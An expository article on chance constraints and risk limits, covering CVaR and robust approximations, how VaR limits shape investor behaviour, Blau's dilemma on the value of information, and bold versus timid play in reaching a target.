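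How conservative the replacement is depends on the tail of the loss distribution. When a light-tailed loss exceeds a high limit, it usually does so by a small proportion, so the average of the worst cases lies close to the limit. When the loss follows a power law, the average excess grows in proportion to the limit. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, with light tails, a profit-maximizing firm under a CVaR constraint loses a share of its profit that shrinks to zero as ε does. With a power law of index γ, the firm keeps only a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the attainable value, which is half for an index of 2 and two thirds for an index of 3. The same difference appears in the tank example, where using CVaR at 99.99% raises the tank size from 174.4 to 179.2 with normal demand and from 100 to 200 with power-law demand.

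CVaR is convex, but it contains an expectation over the tail that becomes impractical to estimate by simulation when ε is very small. If the uncertain quantities are independent and bounded, a cruder formula called the Bernstein approximation needs no simulation. It adds a margin to the mean total, equal to the square root of the sum of the squared half-ranges times √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 4.3 at 99.99% reliability. Suppose 100 towns share a tank, and each independently needs between 80 and 120 units, with a mean of 100. The formula gives a tank size of 10,000 + 4.3 × 200, or about 10,860 units, compared with 12,000 if every town needed its maximum at once.

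### Finding the likeliest failure

Very rare failures usually happen in a way close to the most likely one. Large-deviation methods therefore search for the most likely failure point instead of computing the tail integral. For example, if two towns with independent normal demands, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, share a tank of 305 units, they are most likely to run short when each needs about 152.5, rather than when one needs 205 and the other 100. A first estimate of the failure probability is exp(−I), where I is half the sum of the squared deviations from the mean at that point, measured in standard deviations. This gives about 1 in 1,000. A better estimate is the probability of the whole region beyond the line tangent to the failure boundary at that point. Here the boundary is itself a straight line, so this estimate gives the exact answer, about 1 in 10,000.

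Tong and colleagues build this search into the optimization, so that the program finds the decision and its most likely failure together. The method needs no samples, and the problem doesn't grow as failures become rarer. But the constraints must be smooth, the distribution must be normal or a mixture of normals, and joint constraints need a further approximation. The crude version of the estimate can also produce plans that fail too often. In an example from Blanchet and colleagues, with n independent risks whose tails fall somewhat more slowly than an exponential, the plan fails n times as often as allowed.

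Importance sampling keeps the simulation but draws samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. For the single tank of 174.4, if the sampled demands are centred on 174.4 instead of 100, about 420 samples are enough to estimate the failure probability to within 10%, rather than a million. In an optimization, however, the best sampling distribution depends on the decision, which changes as the optimization runs. Tong and colleagues cite a method that works well for all decisions at once, but it assumes that the uncertain quantities are independent.

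### Guarding against every distribution in a set

A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the decision to reach the stated reliability under every distribution in some set. The simplest set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality bounds the probability of landing k or more standard deviations above the mean by 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to ε gives

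k = √((1 − ε)/ε)

At 99.99% reliability, k is about 100, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution, so the tank grows from 174.4 to 2,100. It has to be this large if demand is 99.8 in 9,999 winters out of 10,000 and 2,100 in the remaining one, a distribution that a planner who knows only the mean and variance can't rule out. But if the planner knows that demand is normal, more than nine tenths of the tank's capacity is unnecessary.

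Deo and Murthy showed that in capacity problems like the tank, each additional nine multiplies the cost by about 3.2 when the planner fixes only the mean and covariance, as if demand followed a power law with index 2. Sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another, have a similar effect because they also contain heavy-tailed distributions. Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, can raise costs far more. In their network example with light-tailed demand, guarding against every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.1 raised the cost by 33% at a 95% target and by 120% at a 99.2% target. With heavy-tailed demand, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

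With the same radius of 0.1 and a reliability target of 99.99%, the planner must keep the probability of a shortage below 1 in 10^430 under the original distribution. That requires a tank size of about 1,000 if demand is normal and about 10^219 if it follows a power law, so the constraint is useless in the second case. A robust solution needs a much smaller safety margin if the planner fixes the distribution of each uncertain quantity and leaves open only how the quantities vary together.

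### Fewer scenarios through decision scaling

The method that Choi and colleagues published in March 2026 reduces the number of scenarios by making each one harder to satisfy. The planner picks a factor s above 1 and, in a capacity problem, requires x/s rather than x to suffice in every scenario. A tank then has to be s times the largest sampled demand. Where safety comes from doing less, as in a portfolio, s times the exposure has to stay within the limit. The number of scenarios falls to

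N = (2/ε^(1/s^γ)) × (ln(1/β) + n)

where γ is the exponent of a light tail that falls roughly like exp(−t^γ). With one decision variable, normal uncertainty, ε at 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, a factor of 1.2 reduces the count from 11,211 to 1,359.

The logarithm of the density has to grow like a power of the size of the shock, which excludes power-law tails. The constraint also has to scale in a regular way when decisions and shocks grow or shrink together. The guarantee holds only in the limit. For any small δ, the failure probability falls below ε^(1−δ) once ε is small enough, but the theorem gives no threshold for ε. With δ at 0.1 and ε at 1 in 10,000, this bound would permit a failure probability of about 1 in 4,000. The ordinary scenario bounds don't have this gap between the target and the guaranteed probability.

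Choi and colleagues tested the method on a portfolio of 20 assets, the design of a load-bearing column, and a problem with five variables and three joint constraints. They used allowances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and ran each setting 100 times. The solutions met the target in all three problems. In the joint problem at 1 in 100,000, the ordinary scenario approach produced no solution within the one-hour limit in any of the 100 runs, while the scaled version solved all of them. But the scaled solutions were more cautious than the ordinary ones, which already exceeded the required reliability, and they became more cautious as s grew. The single tank with normal demand shows the same trade-off. At 99.99%, with s² = 1.2 and β at one in a million, the scaled method uses 64,000 scenarios instead of 296,000, but the typical tank grows from 192 to 203.

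The method of calculation can make a solution more cautious than its reliability target requires. For power-law demand, the scenario method typically gives a tank of 827 units. That size would make economic sense only if a shortage cost about 280 million, whereas the 99.99% target implies a cost of 500,000. Someone who saw only the tank would conclude that the town had asked for nearly 99.9999% reliability.

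Much of this excess is avoidable if the planner can estimate the failure probability of a finished plan. Deo and Murthy take the CVaR solution and scale it down proportionally until its failure probability rises to ε. They prove that the result approaches the true optimum as ε shrinks, whether the tails are light or heavy. In their network example, this cut the excess cost by as much as 50 to 120 percentage points with power-law demand and by 5 to 15 with light-tailed demand.

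## Where the permitted failures fall, and why information can raise costs

A planner who works from samples and allows some of them to fail has to choose which ones. Every chance constraint involves a similar choice, and the cheapest plan allows failures in the cases that are most expensive to protect against.

Suppose three rare events threaten a town's oil supply. Each has a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and no two happen in the same year. A frozen pipe would leave the town cold for a day, and preventing it costs 5. A strike would leave it cold for a week, and covering that costs 8. A storm that wrecks the depot would leave it cold for the rest of the winter, and a second depot costs 60. If the town requires 99% reliability, it can leave one event uncovered, and the cheapest plan leaves the storm uncovered.

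Skipping the second depot is the right choice if avoiding a storm shortage is worth less than 6,000 to the town. But the constraint would lead to the same plan even if the storm killed half the town. The worst events are often the most expensive to guard against, so the permitted failures tend to be the worst ones.

### An investor with a 1% allowance

In the 1990s banks began to use value at risk (VaR) to control risk as well as to report it. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor would behave under such a limit. Their investor trades stocks and a riskless bond continuously and maximizes the expected utility of wealth W at a fixed future date, subject to

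P(W ≥ floor) ≥ 1 − ε

The market is complete, which means that the investor can buy any pattern of payoffs across the possible states of the market. Each state has a price ξ, which is the cost today of a dollar payable only in that state, divided by the state's probability. Prices are highest for crashes, when money is scarce. The investor therefore chooses a level of wealth for every state, within the budget

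E(ξW) ≤ initial wealth

The best policy has three regions:

- In good states, where ξ is low, wealth stays above the floor and falls smoothly as ξ rises, as it would without a limit.
- In intermediate states, wealth equals the floor exactly.
- In the worst states, which have a total probability of ε, the investor buys no insurance and wealth drops far below the floor.

The investor leaves the worst states, those with the highest ξ, uninsured because they cost the most to insure. Leaving any state with a probability of 0.1% uninsured uses the same amount of the failure allowance, but it saves more money where ξ is higher. The boundary of the uninsured region depends only on ε and the distribution of ξ, so cautious and bold investors leave the same states uninsured.

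The table applies Basak and Shapiro's formulas to an investor with 100 to invest for a year and a floor of 90. It uses the same values as their graphs: logarithmic utility, 5% interest and a Sharpe ratio (extra return per unit of volatility) of 0.4. The last row shows the alternative limit they propose, which caps the expected loss.

| Limit | Wealth in good states, relative to no limit | Probability of ending below 90 | Average wealth in worst 1% of states | Average wealth in worst 0.1% |
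|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 28% | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Below 90 with probability 1% | 89.3% | 1% | 35.3 | 26.6 |
| Below 90 with probability 0.1% | 87.4% | 0.1% | 83.6 | 26.0 |
| Never below 90 | 87.0% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Expected loss below 90 capped at 1 | 88.7% | 3.3% | 65.0 | 49.0 |

In this market, a dollar payable only in the worst 1% of states costs 2.6 cents, compared with 0.95 cents for a dollar payable with the same probability regardless of the market.

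In a crash, the investor with the 1% limit ends up with less wealth than one with no limit (35.3 against 39.5). Insuring the intermediate states costs money, and the investor pays for it by accepting about 11% less wealth in all other states, including the crash. Basak and Shapiro proved that, for a common family of utility functions, the expected size of large losses is at least as large with the limit as without it.

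In the tabulated scenarios, though, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. In the example, the investor ends below 90 in 1% of years instead of 28%, which cuts the average shortfall below 90 from 5.1 to about 0.5. The limit reduces moderate losses but increases losses in crashes, when large losses are most likely to cause the credit and solvency problems that regulators want to prevent.

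The investor's final wealth also drops abruptly at the edge of the insured region, from 90 just inside it to 40 just outside. As the final date approaches and wealth nears this drop, the investor buys more stock than someone without a limit would, since a recovery would bring wealth back to 90. Halfway through the year, this happens only after market falls with a probability below 1%, but after still rarer falls the share of wealth in stocks can be about 75% higher than without the limit.

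If many investors behave this way, they can affect prices across the whole market. Basak and Shapiro found that they make prices more volatile in downturns and less volatile in good times. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002) used a similar model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, but found that VaR limits usually reduced volatility and the probability of severe losses, though in some cases gambling in very bad states made extreme losses more likely.

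Failures can also fall outside the worst states. *Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025) considers an investor who must have a stated probability of keeping up with a competitor's wealth. Keeping up is cheapest in a crash, when the competitor is poor. With power utility, a standard type of utility function, the investor meets the target in the worst markets and misses it in the better ones.

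### As the allowance goes to zero

Cutting the allowance from 1% to 0.1% raises average wealth in the worst 1% of states from 35.3 to 83.6, because the investor now insures nine tenths of them. In the remaining tenth, wealth falls from 26.6 to 26.0, because the investor pays for the extra insurance partly by taking money from the states still uninsured. As the allowance shrinks further, failures are confined to a smaller share of states, and the losses there grow slightly.

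When the allowance for failure is exactly zero, the investor becomes a portfolio insurer, and wealth in the worst states jumps to 90. Moving from 99.9% to certainty costs little here, lowering wealth in good states from 87.4% to 87.0% of what it would be without a limit. But at 99.9999% the investor still has no guaranteed minimum above zero. Berkelaar and colleagues found that the harmful effect on markets was mainly a problem when the allowance was relatively large, so the side effects on other investors do shrink as the allowance gets smaller.

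The investor in this example can afford to guarantee 90 in a year because the bond pays 5%, so it takes only 85.6 today. No investor can guarantee more than 105.1. If the investor may fall below the floor with probability 0.1%, the highest attainable floor is 105.5, and with probability 1% it is 108. To reach 108 with probability 99%, the investor has to end with nothing in the worst 1% of states.

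### Capping the expected loss

Basak and Shapiro trace the problem to controlling the probability of a loss but not its size. Their remedy is to cap the expected loss below the floor, weighted by the state prices:

E[ξ × max(floor − W, 0)] ≤ cap

The investor still lets wealth fall below the floor in the worst states, because they are the most expensive to insure, but now insures them partially. Wealth in those states is never lower than it would be without a limit, and the share in stocks never exceeds that of an unconstrained investor. In the table, the cap costs about as much as the 1% VaR limit. Under the cap, the investor ends below 90 more than three times as often as under the VaR limit, but wealth in the worst 1% of states averages 65 instead of 35.

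Basak and Shapiro report that, in many realistic cases, losses in the worst states are two to ten times larger under a VaR limit than under their cap. Most of that gap comes from the insurance the cap adds, since losses under a VaR limit are at most 10% larger than losses without any limit. The gap also depends on how strict the cap is, and it nearly disappears for quite risk-averse investors with a three-month horizon.

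A cap on an average can allow very bad individual outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers often require the average cost of an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, to stay within a budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) evaluated 38 training runs on a navigation task and found that runs could meet the budget on average and still have very costly episodes. In the navigation tasks, performance collapsed before the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes came within the budget. In the locomotion tasks, where safe episodes were common and scored well, programs could limit the cost of the worst episodes without losing performance.

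Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures tail costs directly, but a CVaR constraint can rule out every strategy. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) compared CVaR constraints with chance constraints on problems such as sepsis treatment and equipment maintenance. At one budget, the chance constraint permitted no strategy until the tolerance reached 13%, and the CVaR constraint permitted none until 30%. When the researchers matched the two constraints on how often costs actually exceeded the budget, the CVaR constraint did equally well on sepsis treatment and better on maintenance.

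CVaR limits also fail against a trader who doesn't mind extreme losses, such as one who shares in the profits but loses only a job if the bank collapses. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, proved that in many standard market models neither VaR nor CVaR limits reduce the utility that such a trader can reach. The trader sells a claim that pays out a huge sum M in a crash of tiny probability p. This adds pM/ε to CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. If the trader chooses ever rarer crashes and raises M to keep pM constant, CVaR doesn't change. But the money received for the claim grows without limit, because the price of a dollar paid in a crash, divided by the crash's probability, rises without limit as crashes become more extreme. If the trader's dislike of a loss grows only with its square root, the crash adds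 p√M to expected disutility, and this amount shrinks to zero as p does.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) attributes the failure to the fact that doubling a position only doubles its CVaR. Armstrong and Brigo suggest that the risk manager instead limit expected disutility, using a function that rises faster than the loss. Basak and Shapiro's cap also blocks this particular trade. It weights losses by price, so all the money raised by selling crash claims counts against the cap.

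### Limits that the risk manager keeps re-evaluating

In these models, the limit applies once, to the investor's wealth at the final date, but banks usually recompute the VaR of a trader's current positions at least daily. In *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008) showed that if the risk manager keeps re-evaluating VaR with the latest information, a trader under the limit always takes less risk than an unconstrained one and is less likely to suffer extreme losses. They also showed that in this setting any CVaR limit has an equivalent VaR limit, and vice versa. In their 2001 working paper they called the earlier conclusions "incorrect", but in the published article they say only that the earlier concerns don't apply under the common practice of re-evaluating VaR.

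*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) gives a version of the mechanism that is easy to compute. At each moment the risk manager projects the loss over a short window, assuming that the trader's holdings stay the same. For a stock this loss is approximately normal, so the VaR limit caps the size of the position. If the stock has 20% yearly volatility and an expected return 5 points above the interest rate, a one-day VaR limit of $1 million caps the position at about $34 million at the 1% level and about $21 million at the 0.01% level. A payoff that drops abruptly at a threshold requires very large trades near that threshold, which the cap prevents. *Optimal consumption and investment with bounded downside risk measures* (2010) finds an even simpler result for investors with logarithmic utility, whose best response to limits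 that apply throughout is to scale down the unconstrained portfolio.

The cap exists only if the stock's Sharpe ratio is low enough. When the interest rate is near zero, the annual ratio must be below z/√Δ, where Δ is the window length in years. For a 1% VaR, this threshold is about 37 with a one-day window, far above the ratio of any real stock, but only 2.3 with a one-year window. Above the threshold, the expected gain from a larger position outweighs the added risk as VaR measures it. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (2025) describes a similar problem with limits on final wealth, where an investor maximizing expected wealth can sometimes borrow and invest without bound while satisfying a VaR constraint.

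Traders can also use options to get around a re-evaluated limit. Armstrong and colleagues found that the limit restrains even a trader who is indifferent to extreme losses, as long as it is strict enough and the trader holds only the underlying assets. With access to derivatives, the trader can keep rolling over risky options that satisfy the limit at every moment and again reach any level of utility. Basak and Shapiro say their results keep their general form when the VaR constraint applies repeatedly over time. This suggests that the restraint comes from capping positions at every moment, and that checking final wealth more often is not enough.

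### Blau's dilemma

In Charnes and Kirby's terms, a VaR limit on final wealth is a total chance constraint. It averages over all outcomes, so the investor can plan to fail in a crash. A limit that the risk manager re-evaluates is a conditional chance constraint. Conditional constraints stop a planner from accepting failure in the bad cases, but they can also make information harmful.

Free information should never have a negative expected value, since a planner can always ignore it. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) defines the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the expected gain from knowing the outcomes at planning time, which is also the most that a survey could be worth. Imperfect information, such as a sample or a forecast, has an expected value (EVSI) between zero and the EVPI. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave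 an example of a chance-constrained problem with the order reversed:

0 > EVSI > EVPI

For example, suppose a planner must meet demand with probability 95%. Demand is 10 with probability 96% and 100 with probability 4%, and each unit costs 1. Without information, the planner buys 10 units, which are enough 96% of the time.

Now suppose that someone tells the planner the demand in advance, and the constraint applies in each case. When demand is 100, buying 10 units would fail for certain, so the planner has to buy 100. The average cost is

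0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 100 = 13.6

Perfect information raises the cost by 3.6, so a planner judged only on spending would pay up to that amount to avoid learning the demand. The planner can't ignore the information once they have it, because knowing the demand changes which decisions are acceptable.

If the constraint applies only on average, the planner buys 10 units when demand is low and nothing when it is high. This still meets demand 96% of the time and costs 9.6, so information is worth 0.4. The planner saves this money by giving up when demand is high, as Basak and Shapiro's investor does in a crash. The shortage under high demand grows from 90 units to 100, but the constraint counts both shortages equally.

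Forecasts can produce Blau's ordering and stranger ones. Suppose one forecast warns of half the high-demand cases and never gives a false alarm. Without a warning, the probability of high demand is about 2%, so 10 units are still acceptable, and the average cost is 11.8. A second forecast warns of every high-demand case, but it gives warnings 20% of the time overall. After a warning, the probability of high demand is 20%, so the planner has to buy 100 units, and the average cost is 28.

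The table adds a column that assigns a cost to failures. At 1,800 per failure, the extra 90 units are worth buying exactly when the probability of high demand exceeds 5% (90/0.05 = 1,800). A planner who minimized the combined cost of purchases and failures at this price would make the choices the constraint requires in each case.

| Information | How the constraint applies | Average purchases | Probability of failure | Purchases plus 1,800 per failure |
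|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either way | 10 | 4% | 82 |
| Forecast that misses half | In each case | 11.8 | 2% | 47.8 |
| Forecast with false alarms | In each case | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Perfect | In each case | 13.6 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Perfect | On average | 9.6 | 4% | 81.6 |

When the objective includes a price for failures, all of the information is valuable, and perfect information is worth the most (82 − 13.6 = 68.4). When the constraint must hold in each case, information raises spending because it also prevents failures, but the original objective includes only the spending. When the constraint must hold only on average, the planner uses perfect information to save 0.4 and prevents no failures.

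### The dispute over the method

Charnes and Cooper answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They described the negative values as results that Blau "believes lead to a dilemma". They also complained that he had only sketched how chance constraints were connected to his broader objections about Bayesian and classical statistics.

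Nine years before Blau's paper, Charnes and Kirby had distinguished between total and conditional constraints, the distinction that matters most for the example. They let the required probability in a conditional constraint depend on what the planner had observed. A total constraint in effect lets the planner choose those probabilities, provided their average is high enough. In the example, the planner chooses 100% when demand is low and 0% when it is high. *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming* (1971) had also discussed several ways to interpret the probability in constraints that cover more than one period.

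Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) then criticized chance-constrained programming as a whole in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*. They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can correct a shortage afterwards at a cost. They argued that the two kinds of model can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent, and that much of the practical usefulness is lost in moving from one to the other. They also found little evidence that people applied chance constraints carefully enough, and called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

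In the heating-oil example, a price of 750 per shortage leads a cost-minimizer to choose the same tank as a 99% requirement. If capacity becomes twice as expensive, the cost-minimizer builds a smaller tank and accepts more shortages, while the chance constraint still requires 99%.

Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (1983) that the critics had based a general criticism on a simple artificial example and had analysed it wrongly. They began with "Once again", which suggests they thought the same of an earlier critique, presumably Blau's. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that the objection was tangential and did not affect their conclusions.

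Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considers a planner who knows the general form of a distribution but not its parameters, and who can draw a sample before deciding. Jagannathan takes a Bayesian approach, which updates beliefs as data come in, and introduces a utility function for the chance-constrained problem. With that function, information does not make the planner worse off.

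LaValle objected in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that the problem that used a utility function was not equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so its good behaviour didn't refute examples like Blau's. Such an equivalence is hard to get because the price of 1,800 reproduces the constraint only while high demand is 100. If high demand were 1,000, the same 5% allowance would imply a price of 19,800 per failure, even though a failure would do no more harm than before. A planner with a fixed view of how bad failures are therefore can't match the constraint in both situations.

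Jagannathan (1987) published a response in the same issue of *Management Science*. *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (Nau, 1987) then reexamined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

Thirteen years after Blau's paper, LaValle and Nau both still treated the anomaly as a real feature of chance constraints. It goes away if the constraint applies on average or if failures carry a penalty, but each of these changes the planner's problem. The larger argument over whether anyone should use the method ended without agreement.

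A planner has to choose whether the constraint applies on average or in each case. If a heating-oil company only has to be 95% reliable on average, it could stop deliveries in any winter it knew would be harsh, as long as such winters were rare enough, though its customers would be unlikely to consider that 95% reliable. If the constraint applies in each case, the company has to try to deliver every winter, but it has a reason not to look at the forecast, because knowing that a winter will be harsh can raise the cost of meeting the constraint.

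## What happens when the objective is the probability of success

A planner who follows the P-model ranks plans only by their probability of success. Such a planner can be extremely cautious or bet everything at once, depending on how hard the target is to reach.

### Bold play and timid play

The classic example comes from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). In Shepp's (2009) version, you owe the mafia money and they will kill you if you don't repay it. Having more than you owe doesn't help you, and having almost enough is no better than having nothing.

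Suppose the gambler has 500, needs 1,000, and can bet on red in American roulette. Each bet wins with probability 18/38 and pays even money. Bold play means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Here that is a single bet of 500, which succeeds 47.4% of the time. Timid play means betting one unit at a time until the gambler reaches 1,000 or goes broke.

The gambler's-ruin formula gives the odds for timid play. Let P(x) be the probability of success with a fortune of x, p the chance of winning a bet, and q = 1 − p. One bet changes the fortune to x + 1 or x − 1, so

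P(x) = p × P(x + 1) + q × P(x − 1)

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit of fortune adds ρ = q/p times as much to the probability as the unit before it. The steps form a geometric series that starts at P(0) = 0 and ends at P(a) = 1, where a is the target. Adding them up gives

P(x) = (ρ^x − 1) / (ρ^a − 1)

When the target is twice the starting fortune, this simplifies to 1/(1 + ρ^x). At roulette, ρ is 20/18 and ρ^500 is about 7.6 × 10^22, so timid play succeeds about once in 10^23 tries. If the gambler instead wins 51% of bets, ρ is 49/51 and timid play fails with probability of about ρ^500, or two in a billion.

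The formula also works for larger fixed bets if x counts the fortune in bets instead of units.

| Size of each bet | Success at roulette odds | Success at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.4% | 51% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 55.0% |
| 50 | 25.9% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 1 in 10^23 | 99.9999998% |

The ranking reverses because of how much the gambler stakes in total. The gambler always ends with 0 or 1,000, so the average final fortune is 1,000 × P. At roulette the house keeps 1/19 of every stake on average, so

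1,000 × P = 500 − (average total staked) / 19

Bold play stakes 500 once and loses 26 of it on average. Timid play stakes about 9,500 in total, one unit at a time, and loses the whole fortune on average. When the chance of winning each bet is 51%, each stake earns 2% on average, so the gambler wants to stake as much as possible in total before finishing. One-unit bets add up to about 25,000.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable, and Sheldon Ross proved that the smallest permitted bet is best when they are favourable. *Two New Models for the Two-Person Red-and-Black Game* explains the intuition that a gambler wants a short game when at a disadvantage and a long one when at an advantage. However, Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that a cap on bets can change the result for bold play. With a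 target of 1,000, betting as boldly as the house allows is still best under a cap of 250, but not always under a cap of 220.

At favourable odds, smaller bets make success more likely. Halving the bet squares the failure probability, so two in a billion becomes about four in 10^18. If the house allowed arbitrarily small bets, the gambler could reach the target with probability 1, as the textbook page *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows. But one-unit bets take about 25,000 spins, and each halving doubles that number.

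### Reaching a target by a deadline

Investors usually have favourable odds, since stocks tend to return more than bonds, but they often have a deadline. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that maximizes the probability of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date for an investor who can trade continuously. With one stock whose expected return and volatility stay constant, the best policy is equivalent to buying a digital option, which pays a fixed sum if the stock is above a certain price on that date and nothing otherwise. The investor sets the payment equal to the goal and chooses the price threshold so that the option costs exactly the money available.

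Let u be the funded fraction, meaning current wealth divided by the cost of a bond that would pay the goal at the deadline. If u is at least 1, the investor can buy the bond and be certain of success. Otherwise the best attainable probability is

P = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + S√T)

where S is the stock's Sharpe ratio, T is the time in years and Φ is the normal distribution function, as before. If S were zero, P would equal u, just as a gambler with half the target has a 50% chance in a fair casino. With u at one half and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, the chance is 66% over one year and 98% over 25 years.

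Basak and Shapiro's investor starts with 100 and has one year to invest, with 5% interest and a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. Under the best policy for each goal, the investor has a 94% chance of reaching 120, a 68% chance of reaching 200 and a 20% chance of reaching 1,000. For any goal above the 105.1 that bonds guarantee, an investor who follows the best policy and misses the goal ends with nothing. Money left after a miss doesn't count toward the objective, so the investor gives it up to pay for success in other states.

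The lecture notes *Portfolio management under risk constraints* (2013) derive this policy from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms. The investor first pays for success in the states where it costs least relative to their probability, and continues until the money runs out. The remaining states are the crashes, which Basak and Shapiro's investor also leaves uninsured.

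The policy doesn't depend on the stock's expected return, as long as that return exceeds the interest rate, because the price of a digital option depends on the stock's volatility but not on its expected return. A higher expected return raises the probability of success without changing what the investor should hold. In the general case, Browne's option is on an index portfolio with the highest long-run growth rate, and choosing that portfolio does require estimates of expected returns.

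The investor who replicates the option by trading must hold this much stock as a multiple of wealth:

φ(Φ⁻¹(u)) / (u × σ × √τ)

Here φ is the normal density, σ the stock's volatility and τ the time left. The table uses a volatility of 20%.

| Funded fraction | One year left | One week left | One trading day left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 29 | 63 |
| 99% | 0.13 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.03 |

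For any fixed funded fraction below 1, the position grows without limit as the deadline approaches. Most investors never reach the extreme positions, because by then their wealth is close to either the goal or zero. But a half-funded investor with one day left borrows enough to hold 63 times their wealth in stock, so a 1.6% fall wipes them out. At this volatility, a stock falls that much on about one day in ten. In the model, the investor sells continuously as the price falls, and their wealth never goes below zero, but a real investor who trades once a day could end up deep in debt.

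This last-minute gamble disappears if the investor doesn't know when the deadline is. *Optimally Investing to Reach a Bequest Goal* (Bayraktar and Young, 2016) considers someone who wants to leave a certain sum at death and faces a constant risk of dying. If this person spends nothing from the account, the best policy is to keep a constant fraction of wealth in stock until reaching the goal. That fraction doesn't depend on the size of the goal, and the investor never goes broke. The policy can still be very aggressive. With 20 years to live on average and the same market as above, the investor holds about 2.9 times their wealth in stock.

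Investors with a goal can also respond to bad markets in the opposite way to ordinary investors. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (Liang, Strub and colleagues, 2026) studies investors who want to reach a goal as soon as possible. It finds that they may hold more stock when its expected return falls, and may keep some even as volatility grows without limit. Moving everything into the safe asset would protect their wealth but make the goal unreachable. The paper also finds that less patient investors take more risk, which makes both early success and a large shortfall more likely.

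### The switch between caution and gambling

Maximizing the probability of success is the same as maximizing expected utility when utility is 1 for outcomes at or above the target and 0 for outcomes below it. If a safe plan reaches the target, taking risks can lower the probability of success but not raise it. If no safe plan does, the planner must take some risk to have any chance of success, and the severity of the failures doesn't affect the objective.

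*Portfolio Choice with Competing Precautionary and Accumulation Goals* (Campbell, Capponi and Parashar, 2026) gives a simple example. An investor has one period left and can at most double their wealth, on what is effectively a coin flip. If the goal is 100, an investor with 100 or more is in the "lock-in region" and can secure the goal with the safe asset. Between 50 and 100, the best chance of reaching the goal is one half. Below 50, the chance is zero for every portfolio, so under this objective an investor with 49 has no reason to keep it rather than throw it away.

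The switch matters when someone sets a reliability target that no plan can meet. Suppose the investor with 100 must reach 120 with 99% probability. The best attainable probability is 94%, and the chance constraint doesn't specify what to do when no plan satisfies it. If the system falls back on the most probable plan, it buys the digital option and accepts a 6% chance of losing everything, although bonds would have given 105 for certain. Demanding 99.9999% instead of 99% makes no difference, because the fallback plan is the same. The designer could instead lower the goal, or have the system stop and report that no plan qualifies.

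Falling back on the plan most likely to succeed is harmless if no option trades small failures for large ones. A town that needs a tank of 146.5 but can afford only 130 builds the smaller tank, which is enough in 93.3% of winters. In the other winters, the town runs short by about 9 units on average. But suppose a contractor offers a tank of 180 for the same money, with a 5% chance that it bursts and the town loses all its oil. This tank gets the town through 95% of winters, so it is the optimal choice under the P-model. The town now runs short slightly less often, but nearly every failure leaves it with no oil.

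### Safety-first and goals-based investing

In 1952 the British economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule for investors, which is to choose the portfolio least likely to return less than some disastrous level d. If returns are normal with mean m and standard deviation s, this means choosing the portfolio with the highest value of

(m − d) / s

Suppose a steady portfolio has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 5%, while a volatile one has 9% and 18%. If disaster means losing more than 10%, the steady portfolio fails 0.1% of the time and the volatile one 15%. If disaster means returning less than 7%, the steady portfolio fails 66% of the time and the volatile one 46%. For a given mean, more spread lowers the ratio (mean − d)/(standard deviation) when the mean is above the disaster level d and raises it when the mean is below d. Safety first is therefore cautious only if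 the investor sets d low enough.

Maximizing the probability of success makes most sense when falling below the threshold does real harm, as it does for a farming family that goes hungry below a certain harvest. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) argues that applying expected utility theory to such farmers requires highly restrictive assumptions and doesn't describe a reasonable way of making decisions. Roumasset prefers a lexicographic rule, under which farmers consider income only among options that are safe enough. This resembles a chance constraint, except that a farmer with no option that is safe enough takes the safest one available.

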